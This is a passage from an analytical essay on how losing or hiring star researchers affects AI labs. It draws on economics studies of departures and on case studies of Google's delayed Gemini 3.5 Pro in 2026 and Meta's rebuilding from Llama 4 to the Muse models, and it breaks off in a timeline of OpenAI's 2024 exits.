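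A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with an enterprise value (roughly, the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, less its cash) about 2.3% higher a year later. This estimate accounts for the company's assets and the size of its workforce, including AI staff. Operating earnings were 1.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also compared companies whose rank had jumped sharply with companies whose rank had not, matching them on earlier rank, number of AI staff, assets and value. Over the following years, the companies that had jumped were worth about 10% more than their matches.

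Matching makes it less likely that the companies that jumped were simply larger or already rising faster, but it can't rule out a common cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a promising new plan will attract both engineers and investors. Their data also provide little direct evidence about frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample because they were not publicly listed, and DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet. JPMorgan Chase and Walmart are among the ten most central American companies. The result mostly concerns ordinary companies that hire people to apply AI, and the data end at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

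Their findings on who attracts AI staff are more useful for understanding labs. The top tenth of companies received 56% of AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet the companies at the centre changed often. In an average year, about 73% of the central American companies kept their place in the AI network, compared with more than 90% in the network of other workers. A company that attracts the best AI staff one year has a fair chance of losing that position within a few years, which makes DeepMind's decline as a recruiter look less exceptional.

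### What the old employer loses

Losses are harder to measure than gains because people often leave employers already in trouble. A lab may do badly after a departure for the same reason the person left. Some economists have therefore studied staff losses that had nothing to do with the employer's prospects.

Sudden deaths are one such case. In *Superstar Extinction*, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 scientists, from a group of 10,349 elite American life scientists, who had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. Each had about 47 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The study paired these co-authors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators were still alive, and compared their publications before and after the death.

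The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 people, that equals losing the work of two to four scientists, in addition to the star's own. Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than others, and the difference could be due to chance, so the main problem was not the loss of the star's labor on joint projects. Losing a star with good connections to funding bodies did no extra harm. The co-authors who lost most worked on topics close to the star's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

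The study's finding probably carries over to people who set the direction of research at frontier labs. If a lab loses its best thinker on architecture, the harm should fall mainly on others who work on architecture, and hiring a competent engineer won't repair it. Unlike a dead scientist's scattered co-authors, though, a lab's researchers have managers who can appoint a new leader or move the whole group to another problem. A researcher who joins a rival can also keep producing ideas, and a competitor now benefits from them. The study could not measure that kind of loss.

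In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and later from Austrian ones. About 15% of scientists lost their posts, including Albert Einstein and Max Born. In *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact*, Waldinger (2012) compared departments that lost people with departments that did not. Losing 10% of its staff lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations at first, and the affected departments were still producing less almost 50 years later. Losing star scientists reduced output the most.

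The professors who remained in those departments, however, seem to have worked as well as before. *Peer Effects in Science*, another study of the dismissals, found that a professor's output did not depend on the quality of local colleagues but depended heavily on the quality of co-authors, wherever they worked. Doctoral students, by contrast, were strongly affected by the quality of their own department. If labs are similar, a departure hurts the leaver's collaborators and the newest staff but has little effect on most others.

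A frontier lab is unlikely to suffer for anything like 50 years, because it hires constantly and its most valuable knowledge goes out of date quickly. But a university department that has lost its best people may find it hard to attract others as good, and a lab could have the same problem for a few years.

A former employee can also hurt the old firm by competing with it. Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Who leaves, where to, and why worry*, using US Census Bureau data on law firms. Highly paid employees were less likely than others to leave, but those who did were more likely to start a new firm. In the 2009 draft, they estimated that each employee who left for a newly founded firm reduced the old firm's annual revenue by about $269 per employee, or nearly $23,000 for an average firm of 85 people. The loss rose to about $52,500 if the leaver had earned $100,000. Moves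 to established firms had no significant effect.

This result probably doesn't carry over to AI, where it would mean that Google should worry more about Discovery Loop than about Anthropic. Lawyers who start a firm can take clients with them and compete for the same work at once, while most AI spin-outs begin with no product and no customers. A researcher who joins an established lab strengthens a company that already sells a rival model. The spin-out effect might appear in AI after some years, as it did for OpenAI once Anthropic had grown. The law-firm study also excluded any firm that lost more than 20 people from one pay band in a year to either kind of employer, so it doesn't cover the departure of whole teams.

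### Why stars often do worse after a move

The new employer may also get less than it paid for. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stock analysts advise investors on which shares to buy, and a magazine ranked them each year by asking money managers whose research had been most helpful. When analysts changed banks, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

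The size of the drop depended on how the old and new banks compared. Analysts who moved between banks with similar capabilities recovered after two years. Those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one did worst, while those who moved to a bigger bank often did as well as before. Analysts who brought colleagues did better than those who moved alone. *Can They Take It With Them*, a more formal study of star analysts, reports the same pattern and finds no significant decline among those who moved with a team or to a stronger firm.

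Analysts who changed firms lost the support that had made them good. One who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days getting information that an assistant there would have found in under an hour. An AI researcher who changes labs also loses the internal code, the tools for testing models, and the colleagues who know why an old experiment failed. This is probably the part of the research that applies best to labs, and it suggests that a famous recruit may produce less than expected for a year or more, by which time the lab may have released several new models.

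The drop could be smaller in AI, however. The magazine's rankings measured clients' opinions, which partly reflect a bank's reputation and sales staff, while whether a training method works doesn't depend on the company's reputation. Banks may also have hired analysts at their peak, when their next ranking was likely to be worse anyway. And the leading labs all have abundant compute, so researchers who move between them have at least comparable resources.

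Founders of spin-outs make the riskier kind of move, from a large organisation to a small one. This makes David Silver's recruitment of three colleagues from the AlphaStar project look sensible, since people who already know how to work together bring part of their old environment with them.

Groysberg and colleagues also found costs for the employers. About 36% of the hired stars left within three years, and another 29% in the next two. By that standard, Noam Shazeer's 22 months back at Google were short but not extraordinary. The hiring bank's shares fell by 0.74% on average when it announced a star. Existing staff resented the newcomer's pay and sometimes withheld information. Frontier labs face the same risk, and Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers partly to avoid it.

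### Knowledge that comes back

The old employer can also learn from a departure. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, examined 154 semiconductor firms and around 42,000 of their patents. After an inventor moved to another firm, the old firm became more likely to cite the new firm's patents. The old firm had gained no skills by hiring, so the knowledge must have reached it another way.

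Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest two routes. Former colleagues stay friends and talk, and people pay more attention to a company once someone they respect has joined it, so they notice more of what it publishes. The effect was stronger between distant firms than between neighbours, which already had many other ways to hear about each other's work.

For frontier labs the effect is probably weaker. Patents are public, but labs now keep their best training methods secret, so paying attention to a rival reveals less. Staff also have good reason to be careful in conversation, because billions of dollars can depend on a method and lawsuits are common. Moves between San Francisco companies may create few new contacts, because people there already meet constantly. Moves from DeepMind in London to California are more likely to create them. Formal joint research, such as Google's with Discovery Loop,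 is a more dependable way to share knowledge than friendship.

### What compute and large teams change

The researchers in these studies needed fairly little equipment. A lawyer or stock analyst can work with a desk and some data, but a pre-training researcher can hardly work without thousands of chips. Campbell and colleagues use the term "complementary assets" for what a person needs around them to produce value, such as machines, coworkers or a brand. An employer has the advantage when these assets matter a great deal and the employee can't rebuild them elsewhere.

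Compute helps frontier labs keep their staff, because it limits most engineers to a small number of companies. It does much less to keep the best-known researchers, because rival labs already own the chips and investors will pay for new ones.

Unlike a German physics department that lost Einstein, an AI lab can also use compute to make up for lost knowledge. If the person who leaves was the only one who could make the 20% saving work, a run that had cost the old lab $800 million will again cost $1 billion. Alphabet's 2026 spending on AI could cover the extra $200 million many times over.

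Waldinger compared the loss of staff with the loss of buildings, using Allied bombing that destroyed buildings at some universities and left others intact. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered a department's output by about 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect of losing 10% of its staff, and the bombed departments had recovered by 1961. Waldinger doubts how far this applies today, because science now relies much more on expensive equipment. His caution applies even more to AI labs, where compute limits how large a model can be and how many ideas researchers can test, so the four-to-one ratio between staff and buildings should not be applied to chips.

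Team size also makes most individual losses smaller than the academic studies imply. Hundreds of people contribute to a leading model, they share code and test results, and several of them usually understand each part. When one leaves, the others can normally continue, and the rival gains knowledge that the old lab still has. The exceptions are people who choose the direction of research and people who alone understand an essential part of the system. More compute won't help a lab that is pursuing the wrong design, and a training run that fails because nobody recognised the warning signs can set a lab back by months. A lab can protect itself against the second problem by ensuring that at least two people know each critical system, but it is much harder to have a backup for the person who decides what to try next.

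## Google in 2026 and the late Gemini model

In the summer of 2026 Google lost several of the people who decided what its AI researchers would try next. During those months its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, repeatedly missed its release dates, and Google cancelled it in September. People who think departures delay models usually cite this case first. It is also unusually well documented, because employees were talking to reporters at the time.

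### From first place to seventh

Google began the period in the lead. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and had the top-scoring language model for the first time, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on an index built from ten tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* also ranks the model first on a separate index, out of 147 models at its release. A week later Bergen and Purnell (2025) wrote in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* that analysts had been saying Google was behind since ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI declared an internal "code red".

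Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview put Google back at the top of the index in February 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). However, the model trailed on some measures of agentic behaviour and on user preference rankings, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

Losing first place soon afterwards was normal. The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The extent of Google's later fall needs explaining. On 7 June, shortly before the first exits, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, about four points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to the copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI made the three models above it, so Google was still the third-best lab. By 4 September Google was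 seventh among labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to Artificial Analysis.

Google sells its models in tiers. Pro was the large flagship and Flash the smaller, faster and cheaper version. Google updated only Flash that summer.

- May: At its I/O developer conference, Google presents Gemini 3.5 Pro. Sundar Pichai says it will come out in June.
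- Mid-June: Noam Shazeer announces his move to OpenAI, and John Jumper his move to Anthropic, within the same week, as Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported. News follows that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel will also go to Anthropic.
- Late June: Google updates the data it uses to train Gemini, and the results disappoint its own staff, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Outlook Business. The month ends without the model.
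- July: A second target, in the middle of the month, passes too. Google releases more Flash models and says that Gemini 4 is in pre-training, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.
- 5 August: Demis Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean and three colleagues leave.
- 2 September: Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash, its fourth Flash model in 106 days, as Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted.
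- 30 September: Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon and confirms that it will not release Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026).
- 13 October: Argon becomes available to developers, businesses and paying subscribers.

If Argon counts as the replacement, Google's customers waited fifteen weeks past the end of June. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) mentions three missed deadlines but gives dates for only two.

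### The August reorganisation

Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it day to day from California. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice-president, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Minutes after Google told staff about the reorganization, they learned that Dean and the other founders of Discovery Loop were leaving. Google said the departures were unrelated to the reorganization.

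Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One said that when something at Google underperforms, "their solution is to just do a huge reorg". Some staff also found Hassabis remote. An engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was "incredibly hands-on". Google disputed most of this. A spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

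Since the reorganisation came after both missed dates, it can't have caused them. It was probably too late to shape the design of Gemini 4, which was already in pre-training. It may have sped up decisions about what to release. Eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, Google had dropped the stalled model and was showing a new one to customers.

### What employees blamed

Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delay on coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on agents that write software. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models gave Axios a similar account. The accounts may not be independent, since the same person could have spoken to both outlets, and all the sources were speaking with hindsight.

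The coding explanation has good outside support, though. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's models lagged well behind on tests of coding agents, and Google's own spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve there. According to press reports collected by Shao, Google began moving researchers' time and compute towards coding at the start of 2026, and by April had set up a coding "strike team" with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved.

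Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the company's structure was to blame for the delay. DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams all had their own AI coding projects, and every release had to satisfy several layers of stakeholders, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*. This no doubt slowed Google down, but it doesn't alone explain why only the flagship stalled. Google was hardly a simpler organisation in November 2025, when it took the lead, and it released four Flash models in 106 days under the same structure.

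Compute may explain that better. People cited by the Wall Street Journal said that changing a Flash model takes less compute than changing a Pro model, so several teams could test different approaches at once. Meanwhile, Google was processing about 22 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a minute for outside developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and said its compute was constrained. A company in that position has a commercial reason to improve the model that is cheap to run. The Journal also reported that Google had discarded internal versions of Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

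Axios, which spoke with half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees, gives most weight to low morale as the explanation for the delay. Some employees linked the mood to Google's April deal with the Pentagon, others to feeling always one step behind. An engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people burn out under constant pressure. Tired people plausibly build models more slowly, but if staff were unhappy because Google was behind, low morale can only have prolonged an existing problem.

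The US government may also have contributed to the delay. In June it used an export-control order to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and its requests delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Google said in July that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". A review could have held up a finished model, but the discarded versions suggest that Google did not have one it was happy with.

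None of the employees quoted in these accounts blamed the delay on the people who had left. Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, came closest when he wrote after the August announcements that "the Gemini leadership left" and that more people would follow. But he was predicting what would happen next, and 3.5 Pro was already five weeks late.

### What Google denied

Google disputed that poor morale had held back its models and that employees were leaving in large numbers over the Pentagon contract, saying attrition had fallen. In July Pichai rejected the idea that Google was losing ground in the AI race. His claim was hard to reconcile with the rankings, and within weeks Google was talking more about the low cost of its models than their capabilities.

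Hassabis responded to the June exits by saying that Google wins its fair share of talent. He is probably right about numbers, since DeepMind still hires more researchers than it loses, but he didn't address people's worry about losing a handful of leaders.

### Whether the exits came too late to matter

The June departures are unlikely to have caused the model's first delay. Google's neglect of coding began about a year before them, and its effort to catch up began several months before them. Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves about two weeks before the end of June. By then, a model due that month should have finished pre-training and been in its last rounds of refinement and testing.

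However, people can disengage from their work well before their departure is announced. If Shazeer had done so by April or May, he could have slowed the work while still employed. That would not explain a weakness in agent work that testers had already found in February.

The June exits could still have lengthened the delay. Google's second target suggests that managers once expected to be about two weeks late, and Argon reached ordinary customers around thirteen weeks after that target. The exits could therefore have added roughly thirteen weeks at most. Their effect was presumably much smaller, and could be zero, because the disappointing data update, the shortage of compute, the discarded candidates, the government's tests and the August upheaval also contributed to the delay.

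Jumper was the most famous of those who left, but he made his name in protein structure and was probably the least relevant to a coding model. Adler worked on coding, where Google was trying to catch up. Pritzel worked on training, and Shazeer co-led Gemini and was its best-known expert on architecture. If the exits lengthened the delay, Adler and Pritzel may have mattered more than press coverage suggested. The head of data-centre design, whose move became public in October, and Jasjeet Sekhon, who left in November, went too late to affect 3.5 Pro.

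The Flash models provide a rough comparison, since Google built them with the same pool of staff as the Pro model. After the May release, the next one took about two months, and the following two came at intervals of roughly three weeks. If losing Shazeer, Adler and Pritzel had damaged all of Google's model work, the Flash releases should have slowed down too, but they sped up. This is decent evidence against general damage, but weaker evidence about the Pro model, because large models depend more on the kind of judgement Shazeer was known for.

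The delay may also have driven people out. According to Business Report's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, frustration over Google's pace contributed to some researchers' decisions to join rivals, and employees told Nolan the same. Google had not yet missed a date when Shazeer and Jumper left in June, so a missed deadline can't have been their reason. They could well have left because insiders already knew that Google had fallen behind in coding and would struggle to catch up. By August, when Dean and his colleagues left, Google had missed at least two dates. Google denies any link between Dean's departure and the change at the top, and planning a new company takes longer than the five weeks that had passed since the end of June.

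These dates best fit a common cause for the delay and the departures. Google fell behind in agentic coding, which made the flagship harder to finish and Google a less attractive place to work. Its attempts to fix the problem may then have pushed some people out. For instance, Google moved Shazeer's compute partly to streamline pre-training. The departures could still have done some further harm, and pre-IPO equity could also have drawn people away.

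Google's internal records could settle much of this, especially dated test scores for each 3.5 Pro candidate. If the May candidates were already barely better than Flash, the departures had little to do with the failure. If the candidates improved steadily until mid-June and then stopped improving, the departures would be a serious possible cause. Project plans would also help, because if losing people slowed the work, the tasks that Shazeer, Adler and Pritzel had owned should show longer delays than everyone else's. None of these records are public, and reporters have mostly heard from people who were unhappy.

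### What Gemini 4 adds

On 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A spokesperson said it was larger than the earlier Pro models. In Google's own results, it scored ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus on several benchmarks and behind on others, including two of the four coding tests that Google chose to publish. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report from the same day that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests, which Google called inaccurate. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, was more favorable and concluded that day that Google was back among the top three labs (*Articles*, 2026).

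Google then released three more models in about seven weeks. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in late October, scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Hydrogen is the family's small, fast model. Neon followed on 18 November and replaced the seven-week-old Argon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

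The table shows Google's rank on the Artificial Analysis index over the year. Artificial Analysis changed its tests more than once, so only the ranks, not the scores, are comparable.

| Date | Google's best-placed model | Place on the index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1st |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1st |
| 7 June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4th |
| Early September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10th |
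| Late October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd |

Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* also reports that the model ranks second on the Vals Index, another independent ranking, and first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Artificial Analysis called the overall gain over Carbon small. Zvi found that users said little about Neon but that their comments were very positive, though Google employees had amplified most of the praise. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, one of the enthusiasts, thought Neon was unusually good at teaching.

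The recovery fits well with the explanation that Google was late because it had neglected coding agents. In that case, Google should have recovered once the work that began early in 2026 paid off. The first signs came from the small models. In September Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of the runs on DeepSWE, a test in which agents change an existing codebase on request. Claude Opus 5 did about as well, at five times the cost per task. Two months later Neon led the coding-agent index. Google recovered without any of the people it had lost coming back, which suggests their departure was not the main reason it was late.

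In August the analyst Max Kan wrote that DeepMind was for all practical purposes "no longer a frontier lab". Birchtree's *How cooked is Gemini?* (2026) called that overdramatic even then. The forecasting firm FutureSearch gave Gemini 4 a 90% chance of being generally available by the end of 2027 and, if it was, a 72% chance of reaching the index's top five, which makes the chance of both about 65%. Carbon ranked first within about three months.

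Still, this doesn't prove that the departures were harmless. Gemini 4 was in pre-training in July, so Google must have settled much of its design earlier, probably while Shazeer was still co-leading Gemini and before Dean and Vinyals had left. His ideas may have contributed to the recovery. Argon was also larger than its predecessors, and Google has the resources to make up for some lost skill with more compute. The models that Google designs from scratch under Kavukcuoglu will be a fairer test, but most of them won't appear until 2027, and there will still be no way to compare them with what Google would have built if everyone had stayed.

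Labs that have not lost their leaders sometimes cancel flagship models too. In September OpenAI, which Shazeer had just joined, scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares closed about 5% to 6% lower on Monday 22 June, cutting the company's value by roughly $250 billion to $270 billion. Reports linked the fall to the departures of Shazeer and Jumper. Investors probably took the exits as a sign that people who knew Google's models from the inside expected the company to lose to its rivals. If the fall had reflected only the loss of the two men's work, they would have been worth an average of at least $125 billion each to Google. A training method that saves a lab $200 million per run would have to be used for 625 runs to be worth that much.

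The figure is a rough measure even of what investors believed. Both men had announced their moves several days earlier, and shares in a company this closely watched normally react within hours. Part of the delay came from a public holiday that closed American markets on Friday 19 June. Investors may also have needed time to decide that two exits in one week were a pattern. But they were also worried that Monday about how much the big technology companies were spending on AI, and Alphabet was among the heaviest spenders. In July it reported that its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had turned negative.

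The two worries also reinforce each other. An investor who doubts that $190 billion of spending in a year will pay off will doubt it more after hearing that the co-leader of the main model has left for a competitor. Some of the fall probably came from both worries together, so it can't be divided cleanly between them.

When Bloomberg reported in July that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3%, about half as much as on 22 June. Taken at face value, the two falls suggest that investors cared more about losing two researchers than about delays to the model their departure was supposed to threaten. That seems odd, unless most of June's fall was about spending or investors had already guessed in June that the model was in trouble. Comparing Alphabet's share price change on 22 June with those of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would remove much of the effect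 of worries about spending, because all three were investing on a similar scale.

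## What happened at other labs that lost or bought researchers

Google lost several leaders, cancelled a model and recovered within about six months, which is too little time to tell how much the departures mattered. Other labs lost or hired well-known researchers earlier, so they have a longer record of later releases. Most of the people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper left the company, which later spent billions on recruiting. OpenAI lost much of its leadership in 2024.

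For each lab, it helps to know who moved and when, what the lab released in the next six to eighteen months, and what else changed in that time. Most of the scores below come from the index behind Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* and are comparable only within one version of that index.

### Meta and the authors of Llama

In February 2023 Meta published a paper on Llama, a family of language models that outside researchers could run themselves. Its 14 authors began leaving almost at once. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products* cites a Wall Street Journal count from that year, which found that six had left or announced that they would, as had eight of the 19 researchers credited on OPT, an earlier Meta model. Only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar were still at Meta in May 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Will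 Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* Aurélien Rodriguez had joined Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had co-founded Mistral in Paris.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to widespread disappointment. Its two models scored 18 and 13 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to the company's *Muse Spark* (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the team had "fudged" some of the results.

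The timing counts against the authors' departures as the cause. Meta released Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024, after at least six authors had left, and *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) ranks both as the best open models (those whose weights anyone can download) of their day. Five more authors left between the two counts, and some of them may have mattered more. But hundreds of people worked on the later models, so the author list of a 2023 paper is a poor guide to whom a 2025 model depended on.

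Mistral provides a rough check on the value of what the researchers took with them from Meta. In November 2026, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 5 on the index, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. Mistral has far less compute than Meta, so the gap is weak evidence of either team's skill, but knowing how Meta built Llama was not enough for Mistral to keep up.

### The hiring drive of 2025

Meta first tried to fix the problem with its existing staff. In May 2025 its chief product officer, Chris Cox, split the AI work between a products team and an AGI Foundations unit that was responsible for Llama, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). By August Meta had dissolved the AGI Foundations unit and divided the new Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups, as The Next Web reported.

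In between, Mark Zuckerberg had started hiring from outside. Alexandr Wang arrived in June with the Scale AI deal and took charge of the language models. Meta also spent more than $1 billion buying out the venture fund of the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Friedman later ran one of the four groups. By the end of June, Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported on four of them: Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, joined later, as did Andrew Tulloch and at least three others from Thinking Machines Lab.

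*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Zuckerberg visited some candidates at home, sometimes with homemade soup. It also relays reports that Tulloch turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later, and that Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, received hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Wired put the top packages at up to $300 million over four years, and that a Meta spokesman called such statements false. The actual amounts are not public, and much of the money was probably in shares and options, whose value depends on Meta's share price and on how long the person stays.

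Even at the reported pay, researchers cost much less than computers. If Meta promised 50 recruits $200 million each over four years, the total would be $10 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. Gizmodo reported that Meta told investors in mid-2025 to expect spending of $66 billion to $72 billion that year, mainly on data centres. The recruits would have added less than 4% to that sum. If they helped Meta use its chips even 5% better, the gain would have covered their pay.

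At least eight people left Meta's new lab within two months, according to a Business Insider count reported by Gizmodo. They included long-serving Meta employees who moved to OpenAI, so the number partly reflects how existing staff felt about the reorganisation. Meta said some turnover was normal.

Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his exit until the company launched its Muse assistant and a new family of open models. News of his departure came out in September 2026, a day after the launch. Two weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz from OpenAI, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). It was Metz's third move in about two years, after he left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and then returned. Meta can evidently still attract researchers, but it also seems to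 have to keep replacing them.

### How the Muse models scored

Meta released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, in April 2026, ten months after Wang arrived. It scored 52 on the version of the index then in use and came fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 had scored 18, but some of the jump came from a change in how the model answers. The Llama 4 models answered directly, while Muse Spark, like the other leading models of 2026, works through a problem at length first, which raises scores on hard questions.

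Kan and colleagues were less impressed because they found that Muse Spark trailed two open Chinese models from around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. By that comparison Meta had slipped, since its 2024 models had led the open field. They also thought Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its position in April, and results from the next few months supported that view. Successive Muse Spark models scored 43, 51 and 54 in four months on a later version of the index, according to OODAloop's *Muse Spark 1.2*.

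The table compares Meta's best-scoring model with the leading model at four dates. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The October scores, from the launch of Muse Wonder, come from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Only the gaps between the two models can be compared across rows, and even those only with care.

| Date | Meta's best model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
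|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| Late November 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 15 |

After the October result, Meta appeared to have caught up, but the gap then widened because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Muse Wonder, the standard version, scored 52 at launch and 44 on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, although the model was the same. That left it 21 points behind Fable 5.2.

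Five of the nine tests in the revised index measure work by agents, such as changing a codebase or carrying out office tasks. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark's agentic performance did not stand out. Meta has probably improved quickly at answering questions but more slowly at the long tasks that rivals now compete on. It does better on price, as the small Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

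In July, Kan and colleagues, who were optimistic about Meta, did not expect it to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026 even if things went well. With less than a month left in the year, Meta has not matched them, but it is much closer than it was with Llama 4.

### Whether the recruits made the difference

Meta changed nearly everything at once. Kan and colleagues projected that it would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although its advertising and recommendation systems use much of it. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a cluster that Kan and colleagues describe as 27 data centres on six campuses in Ohio.

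Meta also changed how it gets training data. In May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to make practice tasks for its models full-time. For comparison, the data company Mercor logged about 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter, roughly the hours of 4,800 full-time workers. Meta had also started recording employees' screens and keystrokes, because recordings of real office work help its engineers write realistic tasks.

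The task-making unit came after Muse Spark, so it can't have contributed to that model. More chips alone don't explain the recovery either, because Meta already owned one of the world's largest stocks of them when it trained Llama 4. The company must have improved how it used its compute between April 2025 and April 2026, which suggests the cause was the people or the way they were managed.

Separating the effect of the recruits from that of the new management is much harder. Wang was both a recruit and the new manager, and his appointment brought in many of the others. A competent new manager might have achieved much the same with Meta's old staff. Wei and Chung did have experience with the kind of reasoning models that Meta lacked, but OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that such models worked, and DeepSeek published its method for training one in January 2025. The recruits therefore probably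 saved Meta time more than they revealed secrets.

The hiring drive also hurt Meta in ways the scores don't measure. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its fundamental research group and its AI infrastructure teams. LeCun called Wang "young and inexperienced", predicted that more people would leave, and raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, whose founding team came almost entirely from Meta's research organisation. Kan and colleagues, writing before Tulloch resigned, thought that letting top researchers leave could be a death sentence for Meta's lab. That now looks exaggerated, since Meta released Muse Wonder a month after Tulloch left, though his work on it was presumably finished.

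### OpenAI after the exits of 2024

OpenAI lost leaders in nearly every area of its research within eight months. Observer's *OpenAI Is Rapidly Losing Senior Members to Rival Anthropic* (2024) covers the departures up to August.

- February: Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder, leaves and later starts a company.
- May: Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, leaves and starts Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike resigns over safety.
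- August: John Schulman, co-founder and co-head of post-training, goes to Anthropic. Peter Deng, a vice-president of product, has also left. Greg Brockman, the president, begins a sabbatical until the end of the year.
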